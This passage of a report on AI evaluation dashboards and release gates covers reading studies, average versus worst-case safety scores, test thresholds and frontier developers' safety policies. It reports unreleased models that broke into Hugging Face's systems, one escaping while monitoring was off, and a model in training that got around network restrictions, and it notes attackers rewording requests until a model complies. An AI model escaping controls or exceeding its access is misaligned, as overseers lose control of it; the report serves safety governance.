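| Task | Correct with raw files | Correct with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a requirement by weakness | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
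| Find a score and its margin of error | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Trace a score to its benchmarks | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Count what had been tested | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Count the results in each colour band | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Find one of the model's answers | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Most of the improvement came from ranking requirements and counting bands, where VERA had already sorted them. The dashboard helped much less when people had to find one of the model's answers, which a reviewer needs to do to check a score against her own judgement.

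People did worse with the dashboard on only one task, counting what had been tested. The log lists benchmarks line by line, while VERA groups them under requirements, so its readers had to open the groups and add up the benchmarks. With ten participants, the drop from seven to three could easily be chance, but the grouping is a plausible cause. The mistake matters in a release review because a reviewer who doesn't know how much staff tested can't tell how much a green result covers.

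Quériaux and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of benchmarks one click away from the grouped view, but they have not tested this. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) offers indirect support. In that study, ten machine-learning practitioners worked with a tool that displayed the same information in several ways. They often used all the displays and asked to be able to switch between them. This shows that people want more than one view, but not that having more than one helps them count more accurately.

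Some of the overall improvement may come from practice, because everyone used the raw files first. The researchers had prepared two sets of questions to reduce this problem, but after several people dropped out, eight of the remaining ten had received the same set in the first round. The dashboard's links, which took people straight to the relevant page, may also explain part of the improvement. However, the raw files had only 119 lines, and a full run produces thousands, so the dashboard might help more in real use.

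The typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Saving time could improve a review if people used it to read the model's answers, but it might make no difference if the meeting ended earlier instead.

The bank built VERA for compliance and risk staff, but almost all the participants were researchers. The only one who wasn't got one question in six right both times and gave up on many of the others, possibly from lack of interest. Even with the dashboard, participants got 18 of 60 factual questions wrong. They also had no release to decide on, and someone who correctly identifies the weakest score can still misjudge whether it is good enough.

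### Averages and worst cases

Designers also must decide how to combine a model's responses to different versions of the same request. A model may refuse a blunt request for help with a cyberattack but agree when someone words it differently. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that lets readers switch between a model's average and worst-case scores.

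The researchers took 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks. The items cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. They presented each item to 18 models in four altered forms, for instance in more casual language or with a follow-up asking the model to reconsider. They also built the request into a longer scenario with invented documents and instructions. They gave safer responses higher scores.

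Suppose a model safely refuses a request in the scenario and in three of its four altered forms, scoring 100 each time, but complies in the remaining form and scores 0. The researchers weight the scenario as much as the four altered forms combined, so the item's average is (75 + 100) / 2 = 87.5, while its worst-case score is 0.

Across the 18 models, worst-case scores were 14.8 to 36.6 points lower than average scores. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest gaps, and two others whose averages almost match Llama's.

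| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

A team choosing among the last three models would see no difference on average, but Llama is at least 13 points behind the others in the worst case. That gap should matter a lot if the product will be open to people who can keep rewording a request until the model complies. For an internal tool whose users ask an honest question once, the average is probably more informative.

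The size of the fall is harder to interpret than the difference between models. The lowest of several scores cannot be higher than their average, and it tends to drop further as researchers add more versions of a request. Grading errors can lower it too. Some altered requests may also have tested something other than the original harm. A human rater compared a sample of them with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did.

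Even the worst-case score is an average of each item's lowest score across all items in a category. If a model gives dangerous instructions for one request in a hundred and refuses all the others perfectly, it still scores 99. A reviewer who worries about a single catastrophic answer therefore needs to see the failures, or at least a count of the most serious ones.

The Index also has a slider for how much a model's capability should count, since a more capable model could do more damage. If s is the safety score, c is the capability score and w is the weight that the reader chooses, then:

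score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 would have a combined score of 80 at w = 0, about 63 at w = 0.5 and 50 at w = 1, where the safety tests no longer count. Moving the slider can change which models rank highest, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on one setting.

Emmerson and colleagues let 21 people explore the dashboard and then asked what they had understood. Fifteen agreed that the dashboard encouraged them to try other reasonable settings, and 14 said they understood how the choice between average and worst case could affect a ranking. These are self-reports, and the researchers did not check whether anyone drew better conclusions. In a release meeting, an adjustable display could also make it easier to present whichever setting looks best. A team could prevent this by choosing its main view before the results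 arrive and using the other settings only to question it.

### Missing tests and hidden uncertainty

Skipping a test can raise the total score. VERA calculates the Trust Factor only from the requirements that a run covers, rescaling their weights to add up to one. Suppose the bank had skipped Llama's cyber resilience test, on which the model did worst. The other three requirements would give (0.1875 + 0.1456 + 0.2000) / 0.65 = 0.820, so the Trust Factor would rise from an orange 66.4 to a green 82.0.

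VERA displays coverage near the gauge and lists uncovered requirements above healthy ones, so an attentive reader could spot the gap. Counting the missing test as zero would give a Trust Factor of 53.3, but readers could not tell a test that the model failed from one that nobody ran. A more honest display would show the full range of possible Trust Factors, from 53 to 88 depending on the missing result, which would make it obvious that someone needs to run the test. VERA's designers could also withhold the total until all four results are in. Quériaux and colleagues tested neither option, but their participants' trouble counting coverage suggests that a small coverage figure may not be enough.

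Dashboards can also cover a risk with very few tests. On the Systemic Risk Index, the manipulation score combines about ten tests, while the loss-of-control score comes from one, a set of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants things such as power or survival. Both appear as a letter grade and a number in cells of the same size. Readers can expand each row to see the tests, but those who don't may assume that the two grades rest on equally broad evidence.

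People seem to understand a score better than its limits. In the survey by Emmerson and colleagues, 20 of 21 participants said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Twelve said they could tell missing measurements from poor performance, and twelve thought the dashboard made clear that one overall score is not enough to call an organisation safe. Participants gave these answers even though the dashboard's designers had tried to make its limits visible. Actual understanding may be lower, because people who misunderstand a score don't always know it.

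Missing data can make a dangerous system look safer. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots act as therapists for simulated patients with alcohol problems and displayed the results on a dashboard. As a check, they included a chatbot instructed to shame its patients. All of its patients dropped out after the first session. It had fewer recorded crises involving self-harm than the ordinary chatbots, probably because its patients left before they could express that much distress. A reviewer who saw the number of crises without the number of dropouts could conclude that the shaming chatbot was safer. Showing how many sessions each count comes from, ideally next to the count, would help.

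The tests that did run also have uncertainty. VERA gives a margin of error for each requirement, and the range for Llama's cyber resilience score is 0.355 to 0.395. If the other scores stay fixed, Llama's Trust Factor could lie between 65.7 and 67.1. That range includes Mistral's 67.0, so the half-point gap between the two models is too small to mean much. Switching from VERA's weights to equal ones makes a much larger difference of five points, so a team that showed only this margin of error would leave out the larger source of doubt.

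Most of VERA's other margins of error are zero, probably because VERA reduces each benchmark to a pass or a fail, and a clear pass stays a pass however the software resamples the questions. A reader could easily mistake a zero margin for certainty. In the reading study, eight of ten people found a score and its margin with the dashboard, compared with six using the files, but nobody tested whether they gave less weight to uncertain scores.

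One proposed remedy is a standard description for each result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain how to read a score, how they combined and weighted the results, and which sources of uncertainty they considered or excluded. For VERA, such a card would have to explain the fallback test and the privacy scan. That would help an auditor, but a manager who doesn't expand a dashboard row may not open a separate card either. The most important limits probably belong next to the score, as in "robustness: fallback test only".

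### Better reading and the decision to deploy

Helping people read a display accurately may not change what they decide. The best evidence for this predates dashboards for language models. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists using interpretability tools, which chart how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. The study's model used inputs such as age and education to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

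The researchers first watched 11 data scientists work with data in which they had planted typical faults. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a strange spike in the chart. Only four participants questioned it. One noticed the spike but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six faults, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

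The researchers then surveyed 197 people. Some saw the tool's real charts, while others saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

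Participants answered more questions correctly with InterpretML's charts than with SHAP's and found InterpretML less mentally demanding, but their ratings of the model's readiness did not differ between the two tools. If the same is true of release dashboards, VERA could make reviewers faster and more accurate without preventing any false releases. However, these were survey ratings, and people might take their doubts more seriously if they had to answer for releasing a real product.

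Everyone in the study by Kaur and colleagues had access to a tutorial, but no more than 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on any of the charts. This suggests that supplying a tutorial is not enough. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* also found that experienced practitioners struggled with background concepts, and it recommends well-designed tutorials. Kaur and colleagues propose tools that let users ask follow-up questions and that encourage slower reasoning, but they did not test such a tool.

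People who had used machine learning for longer tended to give lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately. This suggests that experience may help, but these are correlations from an exploratory analysis, so neither experience nor chart-reading skill is necessarily the cause.

The later study *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that people who read charts accurately aren't always cautious about relying on them. The researchers asked 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists to explore a dataset with SHAP. The novices answered 80.9% of the follow-up questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but the researchers think it reflects how the two groups worked. Novices studied the charts closely and let them guide their exploration, which put them at risk of relying on the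 charts too much. Experts looked only at the charts relevant to their own hypotheses and were more critical of what they saw.

This is a reason not to judge a dashboard only by how well readers answer questions about it. A reviewer who is worried about flood claims and looks up only that result may do badly on a quiz about the rest of the screen, but she may be more likely to find the fault. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that teams could benefit from combining novices' openness with experts' caution, but they have not tested this either.

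### Compared with what?

A reader who understands a score may still not know whether it is good. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes leaders who have to reinterpret abstract scores for the settings they oversee, without clear evidence about where the risks are. If the insurer's assistant gives wrong answers to 4% of questions about flood damage, the head of claims needs to know how often the old version and her own staff get them wrong.

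People who tried the mental-health dashboard also had difficulty interpreting its results without a comparison. Steenstra and colleagues gave nine participants, including clinicians, engineers and policy experts, tasks related to their work, such as assessing a chatbot's safety before referring a patient. The dashboard attributed 217 adverse events to ordinary ChatGPT over 30 simulated courses of treatment, but participants could not tell whether this was unusually bad or normal for patients with alcohol problems. The missing feature they requested most was a comparison with human therapists. Adding it would take more than a design change, because many of the measures have no established standard for such patients.

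A total of adverse events can also mislead readers who compare chatbots, because it gives a suicide the same weight as a relapse. Ordinary ChatGPT had the fewest adverse events of any chatbot in the main comparison, while a version instructed to use a particular style of therapy had 362. But there were three simulated suicides with the ordinary version and one with the other. Suicides were too rare for this difference to be statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the ordinary version is more dangerous. Reviewers should still see the most serious events separately from the total.

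Participants also wanted evidence that the simulated patients were realistic. Several were sceptical until the researchers explained how they had checked this, and then trusted the results much more. They suggested putting the validation on the dashboard. Steenstra and colleagues did not test that addition, and its effect would probably depend on the wording. Nine clinicians and students rated the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5 on average, so a label saying "validated by clinicians" might raise trust more than the evidence deserves. Showing that figure would let reviewers decide for themselves how much to trust the results.

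## Release gates: thresholds, reviewers and the right to override

A test result affects a release only if someone has decided what should follow from it. Suppose the insurer tests its new assistant in 150 conversations about emergencies, and in one of them it tells a customer to switch the power back on in a flooded kitchen. The dashboard would show the same result whether the release gate was hard or advisory. With a hard gate, the deployment software blocks the new version, whereas an advisory gate only recommends waiting, so the head of claims can decide that one bad answer in 150 is tolerable and release it.

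### The parts of a gate

A gate consists of a condition; the evidence that counts towards it; the people who recommend, decide and grant waivers; and a consequence for failing. The insurer's two gates differ in nearly all of these.

| Part of the gate | Safety tests (hard gate) | Other tests (advisory gate) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | No dangerous advice in 150 conversations | At least as accurate as the current version |
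| Evidence | Logs of the automated run | Test results and engineers' notes |
| Who recommends | Nobody | The release manager |
| Who decides | The software | The head of claims |
| Who may waive | The chief risk officer, in writing | Nobody needs to |
| On failure | The version goes back to the engineers | The head of claims may still release it |

Even the hard gate relies heavily on people's judgment. Someone at the insurer chose the 150 conversations and decided what counts as dangerous advice, and an engineer who thinks the kitchen question is unfair can ask for its removal. The chief risk officer can sign a waiver. One waiver for a good reason may do no harm, but people who sign them regularly can come to see the condition as a formality, as NASA's managers did with the space shuttle. How hard a gate is depends on who must agree before a failing system can pass, and on whether those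 people want the launch themselves.

An advisory gate can be stricter in practice than a hard gate that staff waive every month. If the head of claims has to write down why she rejected a recommendation, and the chief risk officer reads her reasons, she will probably reject few recommendations.

### What a passed test supports

Suppose the engineers fix the problem, and the new version gives no dangerous advice in a new set of 150 conversations. It passes the gate, but this result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

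If the assistant fails in a share p of such conversations, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 150 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/150, or 2%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test hasn't ruled out 2%. The table shows what that rate could mean if customers have 50,000 conversations about emergencies a year.

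| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 150 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

One failure in 150 raises the bound only from 2% to about 3.1%. The insurer's gate passes a version with no failures and blocks one with a single failure, although the evidence about the two is quite similar.

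A 2% failure rate is worse than it looks when attackers can keep trying. If a harmful request succeeds 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the engineers wrote ten questions and reworded each one fifteen times, the assistant might handle all fifteen versions of a question in the same way. The run would then be worth little more than ten trials, and the upper bound for ten clean trials is about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

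Tests for dangerous capabilities can also underestimate what a model can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A low score therefore shows only that these testers, with these tools, did not find the capability.

### Choosing a threshold

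The insurer could allow one or two failures in 150 instead of none. Suppose an acceptable version gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of emergency conversations and an unacceptable one in 3%. These rates are invented, but they let us calculate how often each rule would block an acceptable version or pass an unacceptable one.

| Failures allowed in 150 trials | Unacceptable versions released | Acceptable versions held |
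|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 52.9% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 4.0% |

The strictest rule, which allows no failures, releases almost no unacceptable versions but holds more than half of the acceptable ones. As before, the best choice depends on the relative harm of the two errors and on how many of the versions that reach the gate are unacceptable. If half are unacceptable, allowing no failures is better than allowing one only if a false release does more than about seven times the harm of a false hold. If one in ten is unacceptable, a false release has to do more than about 66 times the harm, because nine acceptable versions now reach the gate for every unacceptable one.

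The engineers can calculate every figure in the table, but someone has to judge how many delayed improvements to accept to prevent one customer's injury. Once that number is in the software, people can easily forget that it was a judgment. The insurer bears most of the losses from false holds, while its customers bear most of the harm from false releases, so a company that considers only its own losses will set the threshold too low.

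More trials can make the threshold easier to choose. With 600 independent trials and up to eight failures allowed, both kinds of error would fall below 1% in this example. If the automated tests are inexpensive, staff would do better to run more of them than to spend weeks arguing about whether to allow one failure or two in 150.

Companies also choose between false holds and false releases when they decide how to handle unclear evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws on advanced AI, reports that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This policy accepts more false holds to avoid false releases. Another OpenAI rule favors fewer holds. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal review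 body, tries to keep the actions it recommends "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

### Stopping launches by rule and approving them by committee

Ordinary software companies have much more experience with both rules and reviewers than AI developers do. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), edited by Beyer, Jones and colleagues, describes a rule for stopping launches at Google. Before each quarter, a product's managers set a reliability target, such as answering 99.999% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.001% is the error budget, the share of requests that may fail that quarter. If a faulty update causes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests to fail, it uses up a fifth of the budget. The team can keep launching new versions until the budget runs out, after which launches stop and the engineers work on reliability.

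Error budgets settle an old dispute between developers who want to launch and operations engineers who want fewer changes. Both sides agree on the target before anyone knows which launch it will stop, so they can't as easily bend the rule for a favourite feature. A team that never spends its budget can also see that it has been too cautious, so the rule indirectly discourages false holds.

The insurer could adopt an error budget for wrong answers about excess payments. If it tolerates 300 a quarter and customers have received 300 by the end of February, it would hold new features until April while the engineers fix the problem. But the company would need to count the wrong answers, and complaints would miss some of them because some customers will believe what the assistant told them. An error budget also makes sense only for failures that a company can tolerate in small numbers, so it would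 not suit a failure such as helping people build biological weapons.

The best-known research on approval comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used more than 23,000 survey responses to compare teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board for every change, those that needed it only for risky changes, those that relied on peer review, and those with no approval process. Outside approval correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better. The researchers recommend peer review combined with automated tests that detect and reject bad changes.

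The likely explanation is that an outside board knows too little about a change to find the fault in it. A manager who approves forty changes in an hour has the same problem because she is mostly reading summaries, and so does a reviewer who sees only the dashboard.

However, these results are correlations from surveys. Companies with fragile systems or strict regulators may be more likely to require outside approval, so the approval may be a response to slow and risky releases rather than their cause. If outside approval prevented some failures at companies that would otherwise have had more than others, the survey could still show no difference. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates, and the failures were mostly outages and defects that a team could notice and repair.

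The findings are therefore a good argument against sending every small update of the insurer's assistant to a committee. They are little help in deciding whether a committee should review a model that might help people attack power stations, because a rare catastrophe would hardly show up in a survey of change failures. Most of the written rules for such models come from their developers.

### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

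OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the gate does not cover most of the ways a chatbot can hurt someone.

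Staff first check whether OpenAI's framework applies. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but a smaller model made from a model below the High threshold normally needs no additional safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Staff then run the automated tests and compile the Capabilities Report, and the group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

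If it has, staff also write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one and how well they work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the information. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes, such as releasing the model to fewer people.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", and leadership can decide without its participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it "where necessary".

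OpenAI's process is closer to an advisory gate than to a hard one. A model at the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before its release, but the advisory group judges what is sufficient. The leadership can then accept whatever risk remains, which is much the same as being able to grant a waiver, and only the board can overrule it. However, OpenAI documents the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so the leadership could not easily reject a recommendation without anyone noticing.

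OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of these rules, lists the same conditions.

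The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, and a hold that protects nobody is a false hold. But the clause ties OpenAI's threshold to the behaviour of the least careful capable developer. Staying "more protective" than a competitor is a weak limit if that competitor has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise. The public announcement is probably the most effective condition, because outsiders can check whether it happened.

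### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply the framework's strictest rule for the first time in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's upcoming Astra model performed so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model at that threshold can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

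Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI had not yet made a final determination about Astra. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its tightened security requirements and continued the rest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on 19 August that staff had yet to move a significant number of tasks to more secure systems.

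This was a hard gate for the affected teams. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that however long it took to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to widen access later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

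A restricted release like this gives OpenAI an option between releasing the whole model and holding it back. Most customers get the useful capabilities, and only people OpenAI trusts get the dangerous ones. But the public version is safe only if it keeps refusing dangerous requests, and attackers can keep trying. Even if it refused all 150 attack requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be 2%, which is far too high for this model. OpenAI would therefore need much larger tests and a way to catch repeated attempts.

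It is harder to tell whether the Critical rule constrained OpenAI. The 2025 framework describes security controls and safeguards for High in detail but has no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI therefore had to write the Critical standard while a finished model was waiting, then judge whether it had met that standard. The rule probably contributed to weeks of delay and expensive engineering work, but outsiders had no published standard against which to check the decision.

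OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, two weeks before the company placed Astra at that threshold, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company does not appear to have published the rewritten version by the end of November 2026. Its newer rules are spread over several posts, and outsiders have to work out which parts of the 2025 text still apply.

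### Gates before the release

A release gate can't stop harm that a model does before release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any safeguard that staff switch on only for capable models can fail this way, because they will leave it off if they underestimate the model.

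In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI companies had designed their old safety policies when the main worry was the release of a finished model, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*. He said OpenAI now also assessed safety before training runs that it expected to increase capabilities significantly.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context,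 and trace them to safety-critical industries.

With a safety case, reviewers judge an argument rather than check a number against a threshold. The insurer's safety gate checks that there are no dangerous answers. A safety case would begin with a claim, such as "the assistant will not cause injuries through its advice", and then give the reasons: the assistant rarely gives dangerous advice, a filter catches most of the rest, and an employee reads every conversation about gas or electricity. Reviewers can then challenge each step. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations and the filter misses 10% of that advice, dangerous advice should get past the filter in only 0.2% of conversations. But if the same unusual wording confuses both the assistant and the filter, the true figure could be close to 2%.

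A reviewer can also accept a poor argument because it is long and looks thorough, as happened with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. OpenAI's guidelines include a safeguard against this, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the training run.

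The veto lets a single senior reviewer stop a training run, whereas under the 2025 framework the leadership can approve a release over the advisory group's objection. However, extra vetoes add little if everyone relies on the same safety case and overlooks the same flaw, just as a reviewer who copies the dashboard adds little. The dissent report should help, as long as its author looks at the evidence as well as the text of the safety case.

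The guidelines also cover what happens if nobody acts. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was a false alarm. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an important alert in time. Without this default, a missed alert would have the same effect as an approval, and the person on call may be asleep when an alert arrives at night. Automatic pausing causes more unnecessary pauses, but a paused training run can usually continue later.

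These rules are not fully settled. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜, the company was still putting the recommendations into practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the recommendations cover only reinforcement-learning training, so the veto does not cover model releases.

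Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system of gates. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to everyone else, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring and on keeping the model away from the live internet. It cannot do this to the same extent once employees use the model for practical work. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that the model may then have access to the wider internet, employees' messages and the company's code. OpenAI must therefore rely more on the model behaving as intended.

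Reviewing each stage separately makes sense because safeguards adequate in a sealed research system may be useless once a model can read the company's messages. It also gives OpenAI more chances to find a problem before a launch date adds pressure. OpenAI lists pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of slowing down to meet its standards. But the post makes a weaker commitment to review by anyone outside the reviewing team. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that the group does not have to see every one.

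IT之家 reports that OpenAI has a central "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch. A release gate is of little use if staff can't stop a system in time. In September, after a model in training got around the network restrictions, the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The 35-second control would have let employees carry out that decision faster, but they would still have had to decide when to stop.

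ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from the inside. METR will assess both alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. These groups could give reviewers a view that does not come from the training team, but their announced task is to investigate and report, which does not include voting on a release.

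### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that covered the early policies of three developers found that all three had set conditions for halting development and deployment if they could not manage the risks adequately.

Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

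Anthropic has a reasonable case for dropping the pledge. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it would lose influence over how the technology develops, and the world might be no safer. A pledge that a company would break under pressure also gives little assurance and can mislead people who rely on it. But a commitment to pause that depends on having a lead doesn't apply when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to take shortcuts on safety. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead, and a company that wants to continue can usually find some measure on which a competitor is close.

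Version 3.0 still contains binding rules, such as the schedule for risk reports, but they govern the process more than the outcome. An outsider can check whether a report exists much more easily than whether the decision was right. Anthropic can still pause under the policy, but the decision now depends much more on the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Google DeepMind relies more on internal committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, tests with alert thresholds warn staff that a model may be approaching a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability that could cause severe harm without further safeguards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of companies' policies, quotes the rule that once a model reaches an alert threshold, a corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, must review and approve the response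 plan.

Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) described safety-case reviews before the external launch of models that have reached a critical level, and extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company applied safety cases to releases a year before OpenAI proposed them for training. The review is mandatory, but the committee decides whether the case is convincing, and the company's own tests determine whether a model needs one.

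| Policy | Where a rule binds | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Safeguards before release at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI sets standards | Whether a model crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards suffice |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | An unanswered alert or one veto stops the run | Whether the safety case is convincing |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Regular risk reports; extra analysis for much more capable models | Whether the risk is acceptable, and whether to pause |
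| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | A safety-case review before launch at a critical level | Whether the model reached that level, and whether the case is adequate |

The rules in the middle column mostly determine when somebody must pause and review the system. People still decide whether it is safe enough, partly because nobody knows how to reduce that question to a number. Hard gates work better for narrower conditions, such as whether monitoring is running or whether a model can reach the internet. A company can check those automatically, and a false hold usually wastes only a few hours of work.

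### Thresholds that depend on competitors

OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's revised pledge both show how hard it is for one company to keep a strict gate while others release. To address this, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that all leading developers agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build anything more powerful, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company said its own pause in September had hurt it competitively, and gave this as a reason for common standards.

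Shared thresholds would make a false hold less harmful to each company, because its competitors would have to wait too. They would also remove the excuse that someone else has already released something worse. But they work only if the other developers agree and someone can check that they comply, and a company that is behind has an obvious reason to refuse.

OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews, the common benchmarks would combine other evaluations with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Developers can calculate perplexity automatically, although they would have to agree on a test text. It does not measure how well anyone can monitor the model. Developers would still have to judge how much their monitoring must improve before they train a model that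 predicts text more accurately, and they would have to do so before seeing what the new model could do.

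## When the test evidence under the aids is weak

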